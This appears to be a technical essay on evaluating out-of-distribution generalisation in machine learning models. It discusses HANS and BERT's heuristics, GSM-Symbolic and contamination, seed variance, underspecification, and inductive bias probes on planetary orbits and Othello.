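| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical tree (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 100% | 16% |

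Each percentage is an average over five types of sentence. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI but averaged about 55% over all of HANS, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It got that score by answering "implied" almost every time, not by guessing. The other three models showed the same pattern, with accuracies mostly near zero where the heuristics fail.

MNLI contains little evidence against the heuristics. Among its training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with a separate heuristic about the word "not".

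McCoy and colleagues followed most of the steps above when they built HANS. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which it is right and five on which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 items from each template. The heuristics overlap, because a hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise is also made up entirely of the premise's words. They therefore excluded from a broader heuristic's items any that a narrower one also covers. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a sentence like "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction used in the test.

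They gave a sample of the items to people to check that the items were reasonable. Online workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. The workers were about as accurate when the right answer was "implied" (75%) as when it was "not implied" (77%), so their mistakes, unlike BERT's, did not follow the heuristics.

HANS can't distinguish a model that relies on shared words from one that answers "implied" to any short, artificial sentence pair, because the answer is "implied" on every item where the heuristics are right. Control items in the same style, with new words in the hypothesis and "not implied" as the answer, would separate the two. BERT's uneven results are some evidence that it wasn't just responding to the style. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

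McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 added examples of the sentence types in HANS. Most then did very well on HANS, so they were capable of handling its sentences. But when some types were left out of the added data, BERT sometimes replaced one heuristic with another. It scored 0% on passive sentences that entail their hypotheses, probably because every passive sentence in the added data was paired with a hypothesis that didn't follow from it.

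These results describe models from 2019, and even then they varied between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the items where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer ranged from 5% to 55%.

### How much twenty answers can settle

A disagreement test needs surprisingly few items to choose between two rules. Suppose a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions on which rules A and B disagree, giving A's answer on 18 and B's on 2. Suppose also that a model following either rule makes random errors on 5% of items. If the model follows A, the probability of its answers is 0.95^18 × 0.05^2. If it follows B, the probability is 0.05^18 × 0.95^2. The first divided by the second is

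(0.95 / 0.05)^16 = 19^16 ≈ 3 × 10^20.

Even someone who initially thought B was a billion times more likely than A would end up confident in A. The two exceptions are unsurprising, because a model that follows A with a 5% error rate gets at least two of 20 items wrong about 26% of the time.

So a larger sample of the same items would not help any further in deciding between A and B. The remaining doubt is about two assumptions in the calculation.

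One assumption is that the model follows either A or B. A third rule that matches A on all 20 items would score exactly as well as A, and adding more items on which the two agree would not separate them. A rule C could also match A on the 18 items and B on the other 2. The answers are 361 times (19^2) as likely under C as under A, but there are 190 ways to choose two exceptions from 20 items, and a tester can invent a rule for any of them afterwards. If all 190 were equally plausible beforehand, C's advantage would shrink to about two to one. The sensible response is to look for a feature that the two exceptions share and write new items that have it.

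The other assumption is that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. If all 20 items come from one template, the model may treat them alike because of a quirk of that template. In the extreme case, the set counts as a single answer in favour of A, and the odds fall to 19 to one. Five templates that each favour A would give odds of about 2.5 million to one, even if each counted as only one answer. Adding templates therefore strengthens the evidence much more than changing the words in an existing one.

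### Language models with unknown training data

The developers of most large language models don't publish their training data, so a tester can't check which rules fit that data equally well. Instead, testers often take questions from a public benchmark and change details that should make no difference to someone who can solve them.

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which starts from GSM8K, a public set of over 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They added conditions such as divisibility to keep the answers whole numbers. A model can get the original question right by working out the answer or by remembering it, but the remembered answer is usually wrong when the numbers change.

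Average scores fell for all 25 models, though hardly at all for some, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate set, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and performance dropped by up to 65%. They suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps seen in training.

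In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) give reasons to doubt the broader conclusion. They retested 20 of the open models on the versions with new names and numbers. Treating the 50 versions of each question as related rather than independent, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. They also found that the matching had failed, because the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. For some of the 8 models, the change was no longer significant after allowing for the size of the numbers.

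Długosz and colleagues then varied how the models had to present their solutions. When phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, wrote a program and let a computer do the arithmetic, the drop disappeared, which suggests weak arithmetic rather than memorised solutions. They found an explanation other than copied patterns for all but two of the 8 models. All the models had fewer than 30 billion weights and none was recent, so the results don't show how current large models would do. The re-evaluation also didn't cover irrelevant clauses, so the earlier finding about them still stands for the models of 2024.

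Later work still uses the same templates. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three small open models, the newest of them Qwen3-4B, scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. A training method that focuses on the logical relations in a problem raised their scores to between 78% and 80%, compared with 69% to 71% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models rely less on memorised patterns, but the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's problems could account for part of the remaining gap between the two benchmarks. *LPDS* (2026) adds more names and objects to the templates but keeps the original number ranges, so it probably has the same mismatch.

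Flawed questions may also cause some failures. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues address a separate problem, contamination, in which the training data contain test items or close equivalents.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem as a test item in different words, in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish those data. The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The standard filters that developers use to remove test items caught at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

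Duplicates of test questions in the training data can also raise scores on questions that have no duplicates there. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they included duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 was already near chance on it. A model can therefore do better on a freshly written question because it trained on others of the same kind, even if it has never seen that question.

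Testers therefore can't be sure that a perturbed or newly generated item is OOD for such a model, because that depends on how the training data was produced, which they can't inspect. GSM-Symbolic is now available as a generator in Reasoning Gym, a software collection that *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses in research on training methods. For a model trained on that generator's output, a new item from it is in-distribution, even if its numbers have never appeared before. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends variations that have never been public, which rules out training on exact copies but not on similar problems.

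A disagreement test can still be informative when nobody knows whether its items fall outside the training distribution. If a model gives rule A's answers where rules A and B differ, it isn't following B on those items, whatever it saw in training. Contamination adds another candidate, which is to adapt the solution of a similar problem from the training data. This candidate may give the same answers as the intended rule on every item the tester can think of.

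One way around this is to invent the rule for the test, so that the training data can't contain it. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and, in this study, keep notes on what they learn. In one task, an agent has to count flight segments, excluding those in "review queue B8". The task gives Lufthansa as an example of an airline in the queue. Feedback during practice shows that Thai Airways is also in the queue but ITA Airways is not. The hidden rule is that the queue contains the founding members of the Star Alliance.

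An agent can pass the practice task by listing Lufthansa and Thai Airways as exceptions. The hidden rule also covers United Airlines, another founding member, which that list omits. The test therefore includes members that didn't appear in practice, like United, and similar airlines that aren't members. Before using a grouping, the experimenters checked that the model knew its members and couldn't guess the grouping from the label and the example alone. It doesn't matter if the model read about the Star Alliance in training, because only the link to "review queue B8" is new.

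With GPT-6-Luna, the model used for those checks, two note-keeping methods reached about 53% accuracy overall. But the test is designed so that an agent that applies each rule only to its given example would score 50%. On the test inputs that add unseen members, the methods succeeded only 8% of the time. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, they reached 78% overall and 59% to 60% on those inputs.

Part of GPT-6-Luna's difficulty was knowing what kind of rule to look for, so its low scores don't show that it couldn't use the hidden rules. When Qiu and colleagues added a fixed lesson explaining that labels stand for named groupings, without naming any of the groupings, accuracy rose by 14.5 to 16.5 points. Without that lesson, a model could also reasonably read the feedback as a list of exceptions.

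## Repeating the test across training runs and checkpoints

A disagreement test measures only the model tested, so it is weak evidence about the data, network design or training method that produced it. That may not matter to someone who will only deploy that model, but anyone who retrains the model every month, or who wants to claim that transformers learn Nested, needs to test several training runs.

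McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT from 2019 show how far runs can differ. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI, and they mostly got the same items right. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

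On the HANS pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, how much the copies' scores varied depended on the kind of pair. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, the worst copy scored 0.0% and the best 66.2%.

| Kind of pair (the hypothesis does not follow) | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
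| Premise with a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Premise with two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Premise in the passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The choice of test items can't explain this variation between copies, because they all answered the same items. Even if each copy had answered a fresh sample of 1,000 items, the number HANS has of each kind, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.2 points around a mean of 19%. The actual standard deviation was 17 points.

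In the passive row, by contrast, every copy failed. Repeating the run therefore separates two kinds of failure that look the same in a single model. The failure on swapped subjects depends heavily on the seed. The failure on passives comes from the training procedure, at least with this pretrained BERT, so a new seed won't fix it.

### How many runs, and what to change between them

Suppose a fraction q of runs would learn the heuristic. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)^n, the same expression as for rare test items. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that n clean runs leave open:

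| Runs, all following the intended rule | Share of future runs that could still follow the heuristic (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Five runs are usually enough to detect large variation in results. If each run is equally likely to learn either of two rules, all five will learn the same one only about 6% of the time. But five runs without a failure are far from enough to rule out a common one.

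The simplest thing to vary is the seed, ideally with separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work on fine-tuned language models which found that the two contribute equally to the variation. Pretraining also adds variation. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that their copies would have differed even more if each had started from its own pretrained BERT, and a later group released 25 separately pretrained BERTs after finding that repeating this stage can change results significantly. Outsiders can't repeat pretraining for the largest language models, so their conclusions apply only to the released model. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times is no substitute for retraining, because only the sampling of its words varies while its weights stay the same.

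A report of such an experiment should give every run's score on both tests, because the average may not be close to any single run's score. If half the runs follow the intended rule perfectly and half follow the heuristic, mean accuracy on the disagreement set is 50%, although every run scores either 100% or 0%.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave differently once in use.

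D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests to find the differences. A stratified test breaks the score down by subgroup, for example by patients' skin type for a model that classifies skin conditions. A shifted test changes the distribution, for example by giving a model that grades eye scans pictures from a type of camera that was not used in training. A contrastive test measures how much the output changes between matched inputs that differ in one respect.

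One of their cases used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 50 times with different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network 30 times. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary pictures, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on pictures with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

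These spreads are much smaller than those of the BERT copies. No ResNet-50 run did well on pixelated images, so most of the drop was common to all runs and the seed accounted only for the rest. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, ResNet-50 averaged about 26% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Retraining with new seeds would therefore show a developer little except that the seed doesn't explain the low score.

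D'Amour and colleagues addressed the conjecture about pretraining in a second case. They took 5 separately pretrained BERTs and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task, giving 100 models for each task. The tasks were rating how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress tests measured how far the answers depended on stereotypes linking occupations to gender. Models with similar scores on the ordinary test differed in how much they relied on these stereotypes, and the pretraining seed accounted for a significant part of the difference. Fine-tuning a single downloaded model 100 times would not reveal that part.

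### Runs that do not settle

All these experiments test a model once, at the end of training. Qin and colleagues tested their models throughout training, on the question-formation task. Each training set contained 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, and they varied how many of the copied statements had a relative clause modifying the subject.

| Copied statements with a relative clause on the subject | Typical accuracy on the disagreement set |
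|---|---|
| none | about 25%, following neither rule |
| 1% | 0%, following Move-first |
| 90% | settled runs near either 0% or 100% |
| all | mostly high, following Move-main |

The mixture's effect is abrupt. Replacing just 1% of the last row's copied statements with ones that lack such a clause made Move-main much less likely. The 25% in the first row is what Qin and colleagues expect from random guessing, so a tester who took low accuracy on the disagreement set as evidence for Move-first would be wrong about those runs.

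In the mixed cases, many runs never settled. Their accuracy on the disagreement set swung up and down while their ID accuracy and training loss stayed flat. Qin and colleagues measured the swings with total variation, the average change between one saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. They saved one every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps, or about 150 in all. A run that jumps from 0% to 100% once and stays there has a total variation of about 1/150, or 0.007. One that alternates between 30% and 70% has a total variation of 0.4. A slow climb from 0% to 100% gets the same value as the single jump, so the measure picks out back-and-forth movement and ignores how fast a model learns.

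In this experiment, the runs with low total variation all ended at 0% or 100%. Qin and colleagues infer that the two rules compete during training and that a run becomes stable when the model settles on one. Their evidence for competition is the behavioural finding that more runs are unstable when the training data mix examples favouring one rule with examples favouring the other.

A model can train stably without learning a general rule, though. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues gave every copied statement a relative clause on the subject and varied the number of distinct grammatical structures among the statements. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the models followed neither rule consistently. They applied Move-main to sentences built like the ones they had copied, but their score fell to about 25% on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was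 unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on Move-main. Total variation can't reveal the inconsistency found with fewer than 5 structures, but breaking the score down by sentence structure would.

### Rules that appear late

A network can also learn a heuristic first and the intended rule much later. This resembles "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to get held-out ones right only long afterwards. Murty and colleagues (2023) described *structural grokking*, in which a network switches from a rule based on word order to one based on grammatical structure after its held-out accuracy has levelled off. An ID test can detect ordinary grokking, but it misses structural grokking because both rules already score 100%.

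When Qin and colleagues trained on the original question-formation data, every run reached 0% accuracy on the disagreement set at about the time its training loss stopped falling, so all of them were following Move-first at that point. Accuracy then began to rise, with large swings in many runs. Some runs were still unstable at the end of training, even though the training algorithm was making smaller and smaller adjustments.

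Practitioners commonly stop training when held-out accuracy no longer improves, and here that would have produced a model that followed Move-first every time. Two earlier studies had concluded that transformers prefer word-order rules on this kind of task. Murty and colleagues attributed those findings to insufficient training.

Longer training does not always lead a model to abandon Move-first, however. Runs whose copied statements almost all lacked the crucial clause still followed it after 300,000 steps. Qin and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from mixing data that favours each rule, and that a model trained on unmixed data learns one of them without delay. Their models are small and the language is artificial, and they caution that the findings may not apply to larger models.

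The practical course is to save checkpoints well past the plateau and run the disagreement test on each. The best checkpoint's score should not be the main result, because an oscillating run will look good at some point, and the disagreement set is no longer a fair test once it has been used to pick that point. A developer who does choose a checkpoint this way should report its score on a second set of items, ideally along with the scores of neighbouring checkpoints.

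### When ordinary accuracy does predict the rest

For many image tasks, OOD accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy, so a developer can pick the model with the best ID score and generally expect it to do best OOD as well. If this held for every task, much of this effort would be unnecessary.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They used a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that 84% is about as far from 98% as it is from 50%. On that scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on new pictures that other researchers had gathered by repeating the original procedure, and for 98.4% among models tested on satellite images from later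 years.

The line usually lay below equal accuracy, so models lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, training length or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it. Methods much older than deep learning also fell on it. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) points to a related result from DomainBed, a collection of image tests, where careful ordinary training matched or beat many methods designed for OOD data.

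This is good evidence for choosing models by ID accuracy when the new data resemble the old as closely as these did, but not for deciding which rule the models follow. If a heuristic works nearly as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, accuracy on both will rise together whichever rule the models have learned. The trend also comes from models whose ID accuracies range from poor to excellent. The 100 BERT copies had ID accuracies within 1.2 points of each other, so the trend would predict almost equal scores for them on HANS.

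Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, including Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose OOD images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each kind of model over ten runs, so the seed can't be the whole explanation. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

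Models with higher ID accuracy can even have lower OOD accuracy. Suppose one network recognises trucks by shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere, while another goes by colour and is right 90% of the time on the training distribution but only 10% on pictures where the colours are switched. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in real data and argued that earlier studies could have missed them by looking at too narrow a selection of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify another cause, which is wrong labels combined with many features irrelevant to the answer. A model has to use some of those features to fit the wrong labels, and this may do little harm until the features' values shift.

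*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment on detecting buses and trucks in which the experimenters strengthened the link between colour and category. The truck score rose by 4.2% on test pictures with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones. Because the experimenters varied the bias rather than comparing models trained on the same data, the result shows that a more reliable shortcut widens the gap between scores on biased and unbiased pictures, but it is weaker evidence about choosing between models.

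*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms for predicting how well models will do on unlabeled out-of-distribution data. The algorithms failed where subgroups of the data had a strong spurious correlation. On subgroups without one, the predicted and true rankings of models agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift, which helps to organise these cases. In a diversity shift, the model sees new kinds of input, but the relation between input and label stays the same. In a correlation shift, a feature that went with a label in training no longer does, or goes with the opposite label. ID accuracy is a much better guide under diversity shift, because whatever the model learned to use will probably still work. A disagreement set is by design an extreme correlation shift, since the heuristic is wrong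 on every item where the intended rule is right. The distinction doesn't explain every case. The new hospital in Camelyon17 differs mainly in how it stains and photographs tissue, which looks like a diversity shift, but the line still fails there.

### False alarms

A model can fail an OOD test for reasons unrelated to the heuristic the tester has in mind, and a common one is the length of the test strings. Some transformers represent the order of tokens with a separate learned list of numbers for each position, a type of position encoding. If no training string has more than 40 marks, training never adjusts the numbers for position 41 onwards. A network could then apply the Nested rule correctly to strings of up to 40 marks and give arbitrary answers for strings of 60.

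Strictly speaking, such a network has not learned Nested for strings of every length, and anyone who needs long strings checked should be worried. But its errors are no evidence that it learned Equal-count. To tell the cases apart, the tester needs strings of both lengths, and for each length some on which the two rules agree and some on which they differ:

| Network | Short, rules agree | Short, rules differ | Long, rules agree | Long, rules differ |
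|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, fails with length | right | right | unreliable | unreliable |
| Equal-count, copes with length | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Equal-count, fails with length | right | wrong | unreliable | unreliable |

If the test contained only long strings on which the rules differ, all three networks would score low. The long strings on which the rules agree control for length.

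The tester can check the effect of position separately from that of length. If the training data include a filler symbol that the network has learned to ignore, the tester can put 40 copies of it in front of a familiar string of 20 marks. The string itself is unchanged, so new errors suggest a problem with the position encoding.

Small changes of format can also serve as a contrastive test. The tester writes each item in two versions, such as with and without a final full stop, that should get the same answer under every candidate rule. If the model's answer changes, the format is responsible. If a model replies "balanced" where the scoring program accepts only "yes", the program will count a correct answer as an error, so testers should separately report answers the program can't read. Asking for the answer in another form can also help. When Długosz and colleagues let phi-2 write a program,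 its apparent failure on new numbers disappeared.

Control items also help reveal misleadingly good scores. Among the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, the BERT copies did best on premises with two nouns joined by "and", averaging 45%. But on matching pairs where the hypothesis does follow, they averaged 83%, the lowest figure for any kind of pair in that group. They probably did better on the first set partly because they were more inclined to answer "not implied" to such sentences. Across both sets they averaged 64%, against about 70% for premises with a prepositional phrase, where they had seemed to do worse.

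If controls suggest that length is the obstacle, the tester can train the network a little further on long strings where Equal-count and Nested agree. These examples teach the network to handle the length, and their labels favour neither rule. If the network then gives Nested's answers on long strings where the rules differ, it had probably learned Nested already, especially if it also gave Nested's answers on short strings of this kind before the extra training.

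## Testing how the model extrapolates from a few new examples

Training a model briefly on a new task can also test what it has already learned. With only a few examples, the model has to extrapolate to every other input, and how it does so depends on which inputs it treats as alike. Suppose a network checks parentheses by tracking the depth, which is the number of openings minus closings so far. If an experimenter teaches it new labels that depend only on depth, it should give the same label to any two strings of equal depth, however different they look. A network that relies on the last parenthesis would group the strings differently.

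*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure called an inductive bias probe. (Despite the name, it does not read the network's activations.) The procedure tests whether a model that predicts sequences well has also learned the "world model" behind them, meaning a set of states and a function that assigns each input to a state. In a board game, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board.

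### The probe and its two scores

In its simplest form, the probe works like this:

1. Postulate a set of states and a function φ that gives the state φ(x) of each input x.
2. Make many small datasets. For each one, assign every state a random label, 0 or 1, and label the examples by their states.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare each copy's predictions on other inputs.

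A small dataset says nothing about the states it leaves out, so many predictions have no right answer and the probe does not measure accuracy. It measures whether the predictions follow the states. Write m(x) for the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on a random dataset. The two scores, for respecting state (R-IB) and distinguishing state (D-IB), are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

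In this worked example, the state is the depth. The test inputs are "(" and "(()", which have depth 1, and "((" and "((()", which have depth 2. Every dataset contains the same two inputs, "()(()" with depth 1 and "()((" with depth 2, and only their labels differ. There are four ways to label two states, so there are four datasets. The table gives two imaginary networks' predictions for the four test inputs, in the order above.

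| Label for depth 1, depth 2 | Network that goes by depth | Network that goes by last mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

In every dataset, the example with depth 2 is also the one that ends in an opening mark, so both networks fit both examples and differ only in how they extrapolate.

Two pairs of test inputs share a state, which makes eight comparisons over the four datasets. The depth network's predictions agree in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The last-mark network's agree in four, so its R-IB is 0.5. Four pairs have different states, which makes 16 comparisons. The depth network's predictions differ in eight of them, so its D-IB is 0.5. The last-mark network's differ in four, so its D-IB is 0.25.

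The depth network can't score above 0.5 on D-IB, because half the datasets give both depths the same label. Vafa and colleagues therefore publish scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect. In this example, we can do that by using 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. The depth network then scores 1 on both rescaled measures, while the last-mark network scores 0 on rescaled R-IB and 0.5 on rescaled D-IB.

Neither score means much alone, because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, and one that answers at random gets a D-IB near 1 but a rescaled R-IB near zero.

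### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the star and its planets every week or every six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On held-out solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). Planets move little in a week, so repeating the last position would also give a high R², but the transformer's squared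 error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so two inputs almost never share a state exactly, and the probe needs a reference learner as a standard for which inputs should get similar predictions. Vafa and colleagues used an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned the transformer on each dataset. Then they checked whether the transformer gave similar predictions for pairs of inputs when the oracle did. Mostly it did not, and it often gave different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

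In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the gravitational force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran the predictions through symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The right formula is Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance. When the search used the oracle's predictions instead, it found Newton's law every time.

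This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned transformer's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. It is weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model's predictions, and if predictions follow no simple formula, a formula search may well return a different one for each sample.

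The oracle also had the advantage of receiving each planet's mass directly. The transformer could not work out the mass from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle to determine the product of the masses. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements reveal their masses. The transformer still did badly, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/e^r.

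The researchers tried a smaller version of this test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they wrote a prompt that gave 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, even though such models are trained on plenty of text about gravity. The test covered five solar systems, and the developers have since replaced these models, so the result is only weak evidence about language models in general.

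### A walk on a line, and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also ran the two-score version of the probe on two tasks with a finite number of states. In one, a marker moves left, right or not at all on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its position. The other is Othello, where the state is the board. They trained five network designs to predict the next move. Each network's top prediction was legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

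For comparison, they also trained networks of the same designs from random weights on the same small datasets. Each cell in the table gives the rescaled score without pretraining, then with it. The line has five positions. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, and Mamba is a newer, related design.

| Design | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
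| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

In the line task, pretraining raised both scores for every design except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. In Othello, D-IB fell for all five designs, meaning that networks that had learned to play legal moves were more likely than untrained ones to treat different boards as the same.

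Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since a network can predict a legal move without knowing the whole board. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. D-IB was also lower on pairs with the same legal moves for every other design, on both tasks. They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the true board.

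Grouping boards by their legal moves is a heuristic because it works for predicting which moves are legal now, which the networks were trained to do, but not for answering other questions about the board.

Even so, pretraining taught the networks something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which player has more tiles, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without pretraining. Pretraining helped every design on this task and on two similar ones. The probe scores don't reflect these gains well, since the transformer's R-IB hardly changed and its D-IB fell.

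The paper nevertheless concludes that models with better probe scores do better on new tasks. It reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but omits their signs. For accuracy on the task about edge squares, the correlation calculated from the published tables for all ten networks is −0.96, so networks with higher ratios did worse. Most of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random predictions gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and therefore a huge ratio. These correlations are not evidence that a good probe score predicts good performance.

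### Kepler's model or Newton's

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit result came from the transformer's design and could be reversed. They traced the failure to the 7,000 bins and the long stretch of past positions the transformer could use.

A network represents each bin by its own list of numbers, which starts out random, so it has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues tested how well the original transformer had learned this using an internal probe, a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from inside a network. The probe recovered the coordinates from the lists of numbers with an R² of about 0.86. When plotted using the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit turns into four fuzzy clumps. A network that can't place a planet accurately will struggle to compute a force that depends on distance.

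To see what such a map requires, they trained small transformers on one-dimensional waves with different numbers of bins V and training tokens D. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

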